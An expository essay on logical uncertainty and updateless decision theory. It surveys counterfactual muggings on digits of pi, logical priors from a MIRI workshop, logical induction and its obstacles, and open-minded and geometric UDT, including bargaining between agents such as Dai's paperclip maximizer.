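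A commenter there asked what would happen if the AI also had to leave nobody worse off in expectation than without it. In the commenter's example, one agent wants 90 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants the same for staples. Without the AI they will fight, and each has a 30 percent chance of winning. To leave neither worse off, the AI has to prefer a 50/50 lottery between the two products to the certainty of either. No expected-utility maximizer can do that, because it values a lottery at the average of its outcomes, so it can't value the lottery above both.

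Another participant proposed that the agents toss a coin first and then build an AI to match the result. The commenter accepted that this works technically but found it unsatisfying, because the finished AI wouldn't embody what the two agents jointly want. The commenter also thought that nobody should be able to predict who will lose, even with full knowledge of the AI's design. Otherwise each agent has a reason to study the design and try to shut the project down if it learns that it will lose. A digit of pi is therefore a poor substitute for a coin toss, since whichever agent calculates it first knows whether to pull out.

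The alternative is to keep the two goals separate. A commenter under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* applied this to a single person with conflicting desires. Without logical uncertainty, the conflicting selves should merge into one agent with a weighted average of their utility functions, but Dai's problem suggests keeping them apart until they know more. Another commenter called this the safe default, since one shouldn't throw away information that is easy to keep and might matter. However, waiting means losing a good deal if it is available only while both sides are ignorant. For the two builders, fixing the weights now seems better if they trust their shared odds and can make the agreement binding. They may well not trust those odds, since there is no settled method for assigning probabilities to logical facts they are uncertain about.

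### Agreements signed in advance

Forethought describes the same tradeoff between two great powers, the US and China, before a rapid advance in AI. Each now controls 10 units of resources. Whichever gains a decisive advantage will control 10,000, and the other will fall to 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, which Forethought represents with logarithmic utility.

At even odds, each power values the gamble as much as a guaranteed 100 units. The gamble is therefore worth 200 units to the two of them combined, and an agreement to share the 10,000 leaves a surplus of 9,800. If either side's chance rises to 99 percent, the gamble is worth about 9,120 units to that side and about 1 to the other, so the surplus falls to about 879. Both powers prefer an even split to the gamble only while each one's chance is between roughly 8 and 92 percent. Outside that range some deal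 is still possible, but the favourite will demand more than half.

The gain in this example comes from risk aversion. If the two powers valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth about 5,000 units to each and an even split would add nothing. Dai's maximizers, which are not risk-averse, gain from the swap because each would otherwise have control in the universe where control is worth least to it.

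Some of Forethought's other examples are closer to this. Clara cares more than David about having resources in worlds where those resources can relieve more wild animal suffering, so David pays Clara if the world turns out that way, and Clara pays David if it doesn't. Another example is a deal on a logical coin. Ava's mathematical research depends on an unproven conjecture being true, and Ben's on it being false. They agree that the one whose work is vindicated will pay the other, with a trusted friend as arbiter.

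Forethought expects trouble with enforcement even though all these parties make their agreements before they know the outcome. An escrow service can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet, and a great power that becomes confident of winning has a strong reason to break its word. Forethought suggests that the two powers grow at the same pace, so that each can retaliate against small breaches before the other gets too far ahead.

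## Designing an agent that ignores some of its own calculations

An agent that honours deals on the millionth digit of pi may still know the digit and use it in other decisions, but its decision about the deal must not depend on it. cousin_it set out the problem of designing such an agent in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI agents. The agent should pay in a counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi, but if someone offers it an ordinary bet on the same digit, it should calculate the digit and bet accordingly.

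cousin_it suggested that such an agent needs a logical prior, meaning fixed weights on mathematical possibilities, which it inherits from creators who couldn't do the calculation. Some of those possibilities are contradictory, but the creators don't know which. Ordinary probability theory gives contradictions no weight, so the people at the workshop had to find another way to assign the weights.

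### Three attempts at a logical prior

Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano already had a way to spread probability over consistent theories. It starts with no axioms and considers every possible axiom in turn. If the theory so far proves or disproves the axiom, nothing changes. Otherwise, it adds either the axiom or its negation at random. At the workshop, the group relaxed the consistency requirement so that a theory only had to have no short proof of a contradiction. A theory in which the millionth digit of pi is even would then be allowed even if the digit is odd, because refuting it takes a long calculation.

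This procedure can reach a dead end, where adding either the axiom or its negation gives a short proof of a contradiction. The theory must then have been inconsistent already, but the proof of that combines both short proofs and may be too long to count as short. The group considered adjusting the earlier probabilities to get past such points, but dropped the idea because the probabilities might then oscillate forever.

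The group then tried giving each complete theory a "quality" score, which is the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency check. A consistent theory scores 1, and a statement gets the score of the best theory that contains it. A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" scores as high as A alone. But A can then imply two incompatible statements. For example, the usual axioms of arithmetic don't settle whether they are consistent, so one can add either answer without contradiction, and arithmetic counterfactually implies both that it is consistent and that it isn't. The definition might therefore give incompatible answers about what the agent would have done, and Omega needs a single answer.

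The third attempt succeeded by taking proof length into account. If an agent doesn't take some action, one can prove anything about what the action would have led to. Such a proof works by simulating the agent, showing that it doesn't take the action, and deriving an absurdity from the assumption that it does. More natural proofs don't need to simulate the whole agent, so they tend to be shorter. cousin_it therefore imagined generating proofs at random, with short ones more likely, and discarding the invalid ones. Among the remaining proofs about what the agent gets if it pays, the share that end in $10,000 is the probability that paying leads to $10,000.

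The same sampling works in an inconsistent theory, such as arithmetic plus a false statement about the billionth digit of pi. Every statement has a proof in that theory, but a proof that uses the contradiction has to include the calculation of the digit, so it is long and gets little weight. The agent can average over theories in which the digit is even and theories in which it is odd, with its logical prior as the weights.

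### Choosing a program instead of an action

An agent that gives the two kinds of theory equal weight pays Omega, but it fails the plain bet. It has no reason to prefer "even" or "odd", so it guesses instead of calculating. cousin_it solved this with an idea from Dai's proposed "UDT2", in which the agent chooses which program to run next instead of which action to take. cousin_it called the combined algorithm "UDT1.5" instead of giving it a whole version number, because it might be wrong.

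Suppose the plain bet wins $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly and loses $100 otherwise. A program that always says "odd" wins in theories with half the total weight and loses in the rest, so it averages zero. A program that calculates the digit first wins $100 in every theory, because it finds the parity that holds there. In the mugging, a program that calculates the digit and refuses to pay when it is odd gets nothing in any theory, since Omega foresees the refusal. A program that pays when asked averages $4,950. The agent therefore calculates the digit in the plain bet and pays in the mugging, as the design problem requires. This assumes the agent has suitable weights, and cousin_it gave no rule for choosing them.

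### What logical induction supplied

The 2016 paper *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, gave a general method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. It works like a betting market in which traders buy and sell bets on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities that change as proofs come in. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain how this relaxes an older standard. A reasoner that obeys the laws of probability is safe from any set of bets that is certain to lose it money, as long as the bookmaker knows no more than it does. But a bookmaker who has done more calculation knows more, so logical induction requires only that the reasoner be hard to exploit.

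Garrabrant explained in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) why good probabilities were not enough. One obstacle is that an agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and a trader rich enough to sway its beliefs bets that it would end up with less if it took the $10. The agent then takes the $5, which voids the bet, so the trader never loses money and the agent keeps taking the $5. The agent could occasionally act at random to test the bet, but this might be disastrous, and a random action may not have the same results as a deliberate one.

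The other obstacle, which Garrabrant called "No Updatelessness for Computations", is closer to Dai's problem. The agent can take 5 or 10, and it knows a bit that a much more powerful predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken 5 if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1. But when the bit is 0, no reward is available, so the agent prefers 10. When the bit is 1, the agent can't affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0. It therefore learns to take 10 every time and misses the reward. Garrabrant compared this to keeping a secret, where people who are evasive even when they have nothing to hide suffer a small social penalty, but their evasiveness doesn't reveal when they do have a secret.

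An ordinary updateless agent would go back to its prior and choose a policy for both values of the bit, but a logical inductor has no suitable prior. Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. It also doesn't reach its later beliefs by conditioning the earlier ones on an observation. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified version, Bayesian Logical Induction, in which it does. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions would be enough for a version of UDT.

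Updateless choice is hard to define even without logical uncertainty. In *The Happy Dance Problem* (2017), an agent has an even chance of finding $1,000, and if it finds the money it can do a dance whose embarrassment costs it $100. It thinks it will probably dance, so it gives probability 0.4 to finding the money and dancing, and 0.1 to finding the money and not dancing. Suppose it evaluates each policy by ruling out the outcome that contradicts that policy. To evaluate not dancing, it rules out most of the worlds that contain money, so not dancing appears to be worth about $167, while dancing appears to be worth $400. The agent therefore dances to make the money more likely, although the dance has no effect on whether the money is there. To avoid this mistake, it needs extra information about how its policy relates to the rest of the world.

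### Averaging over many digits

Abram Demski asked whether a solution to Garrabrant's first obstacle would also substitute for logical updatelessness. The agent in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) has a trusted way of working out what each strategy would have earned. When it faces a mugging on one digit of pi, it considers a long series of muggings on consecutive digits and follows the strategy with the best average. Paying whenever Omega asks has the better average, so the agent pays even if it knows the digit. It changes strategy only when another is ahead by more than a set margin, which keeps it from switching back and forth forever. Demski proved that the agent's long-run average comes within that margin of the best available strategy's, provided that the averages settle down and early mistakes eventually stop mattering.

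The result depends on the choice of series. If the series contains only digits on which the agent loses, paying never earns anything and the agent refuses. Demski acknowledged that the agent's situation is the same whichever series is used, and that the series plays much the same role as a prior. The paperclip maximizer would hand over control if it treated the millionth digit as one of all the digits of pi, but would keep control if it treated that digit as one of the odd digits. Demski's rule of thumb was to prefer the broader series unless there is a reason not to.

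### How far the ignorance should reach

Demski later separated two kinds of case in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018). In "agent simulates predictor", the agent that disregards its extra calculations ends up richer. In the counterfactual mugging, the gains go to a possible version of itself that the agent no longer believes in, so their value depends entirely on the prior. Demski thought that logical uncertainty was most damaging in cases like the mugging. The agent has to ignore enough mathematics to pay Omega, but not so much that it stops understanding the problem and acts randomly, and Demski saw no clear line between the two.

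In Demski's example, a mugging depends on whether a large number is prime, and the agent can run as many quick tests as it likes before deciding. Suppose, for illustration, that Omega would have paid $10,000 if a certain 100-digit number had been prime, and asks for $100 because it isn't. Paying is the better policy if the chance of a prime is above 1 in 101. About 1 in 230 numbers of that length is prime, so an agent that knows only the length refuses. If it also notices that the number is odd, the chance rises to 1 in 115, and it still refuses. If it then notices that the number isn't a multiple of 3, the chance rises to about 1 in 77, and it pays. If it goes on to work out whether the number is prime and acts on the result, it refuses again.

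In the discussion below Demski's post, one participant pointed out that an agent too weak to calculate a logical coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard. As far as it knows, the answer may be one step away. Another replied that the agent could guess from experience that the coin was hard. The first participant then suggested that the agent think for a short fixed time, choose a successor program, and run it. The successor would calculate the digit for a plain bet and pay in the mugging. But after so short a time, an inductor's beliefs may be bad enough that it chooses a terrible program, and if it thinks for longer, it may learn the digit.

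cousin_it's idea of a prior inherited from the agent's creators suggests a natural stopping point, which is whatever the programmer knew when writing the agent. This seems to work well on Dai's three examples. Few programmers know the millionth digit of pi, so the agent keeps even odds on it and hands over control. Every programmer knows that pi begins with 3 and that 1+1=2, so the agent refuses deals that depend on either being false.

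But the agent refuses those deals only if the programmer is almost completely certain of the digit. The swap is worth making whenever the chance of being wrong is above one in ten billion, so a programmer who puts that chance at one in a billion for the first digit would build an agent that hands over control on that digit too. To prevent this, the prior has to treat everything the programmer counts as known as practically certain. The millionth digit is also easy to look up, so two programmers with the same goals might build agents that act differently just because one of them had seen a table of digits. The rule also gives little guidance for the paperclip maximizer, since Dai doesn't say who built it or what they knew.

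An agent could also go back further than its programmer. After a week of discussions with updateless decision theorists, Cole Wyeth reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that they disagree about how far. On the strongest view, the agent goes back to before it existed, knowing nothing about the universe except what pure reason can supply. Wyeth objects that if the agent also returns to its early beliefs about mathematics, one early mistake may make it follow a stupid strategy forever. Wyeth would prefer the agent to choose its commitments using everything it currently knows, but concedes that this has much the same problem if the agent starts making commitments as soon as it is switched on.

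Demski and colleagues suggest that which calculations an agent should ignore depends on what Omega takes into account. In their example, Omega tosses a coin of unknown bias a few times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. It asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it pays $100 to an agent that would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those demonstration tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the demonstration tosses. This seems a better rule than a fixed starting point, because the agent in the prime-number mugging could use it to decide which quick tests to use. But nobody has yet worked out what counts as an observation when an agent learns something only by thinking for longer.

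### The cost of not learning

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines that Omega returns every week, forever, and makes the same request based on the same digit of pi. If it was right to pay once, UDT recommends paying every time, since the costs and the hypothetical gains grow together. Demski expects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for giving up so much money for a world that never existed. He wants an agent that behaves updatelessly for a time but eventually acts on what it knows about the digit.

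This is a form of open-minded updatelessness, which lets the agent revise its prior in some ways without fully updating on what it learns. The term comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), which deals with agents that become aware of new possibilities and does not address logical updatelessness.

Demski made a concrete proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). In his example, an AI doesn't know at first whether people value rainbows or puppies. Puppies are slightly harder to make. Under each possible set of values, what happens in the world where people have the other set also matters. Making rainbows everywhere then has an expected value of 100, while making whichever thing people turn out to want has an expected value of 95. A UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies.

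Demski treats the possibilities as parties to a bargain. The agent follows the Nash solution, where the disagreement point is what the agent would have done if it had updated normally. If the parties fail to agree, the agent does that instead. cousin_it objected that rainbows everywhere is the right answer on Demski's assumptions, because it doesn't matter under either set of values which world is real. Demski replied that people have true values, and that whichever these are, the bargain serves them at least as well as ordinary updating would.

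The same protection would rule out Dai's swap. If the parties to the bargain are "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even", the paperclip maximizer would keep control in the odd world without a deal, and the swap would leave it worse off there. Demski had noticed in 2024 that the losing side of a counterfactual mugging has no reason to bargain, but imagined that it might agree to pay sometimes as part of a larger deal.

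Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on logically updateless agents, replied under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that no general solution exists. An agent that acts on what it learns can learn something that hurts it, while an agent that doesn't is stuck with its early beliefs. Soto thinks an agent can't tell in advance which information is safe to use. Demski answered that an agent could pay Omega on some occasions and refuse on others, gaining some of the benefits of each approach. Soto replied that the agent still has to choose one or the other in each decision. This objection is especially damaging in Dai's case, because the paperclip maximizer decides only once and could compromise only by randomizing.

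The benefit of committing early can also lead to a commitment race, in which parties rush to bind themselves before they learn about each other. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and a driver who has visibly committed to going straight forces the other to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to commit first, and if both commit, they crash. *Open-minded updatelessness* raises the worry that such races could push early advanced AIs into hasty commitments while they still know little.

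Thinking about an opponent can reveal what it will do, so an agent may want to commit before it has thought much. Dai included this difficulty in a 2023 list of open problems in decision theory, describing it as a commitment race that extends into "logical time", where being first means having calculated less. Dai considered most of the problems on the list wide open, and had by then mostly stopped working on decision theory. Dai recalled that UDT had looked like a clear advance early on because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody yet knew how long the remaining ones would stay open.

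A simpler proposal is to ignore observations but use every calculation. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a real coin, but refuses when the deal depends on a digit of pi it has already calculated. In Dai's case, it keeps control and gives up the gains from the swap. This may be tolerable if deals on logical coins are rare, and an agent that expects one can still commit to it in advance.

Under this proposal, the paperclip maximizer in Dai's story would have a reason to avoid thinking, even though the proposal is attractive mainly because it seems to give an agent no such reason. The maximizer first hears from Omega that the digit is odd, which is an observation, and then checks this by calculation. It would hand over control if it relied on Omega's word, but keep control once it had checked. Before checking, it would therefore prefer not to calculate the digit.
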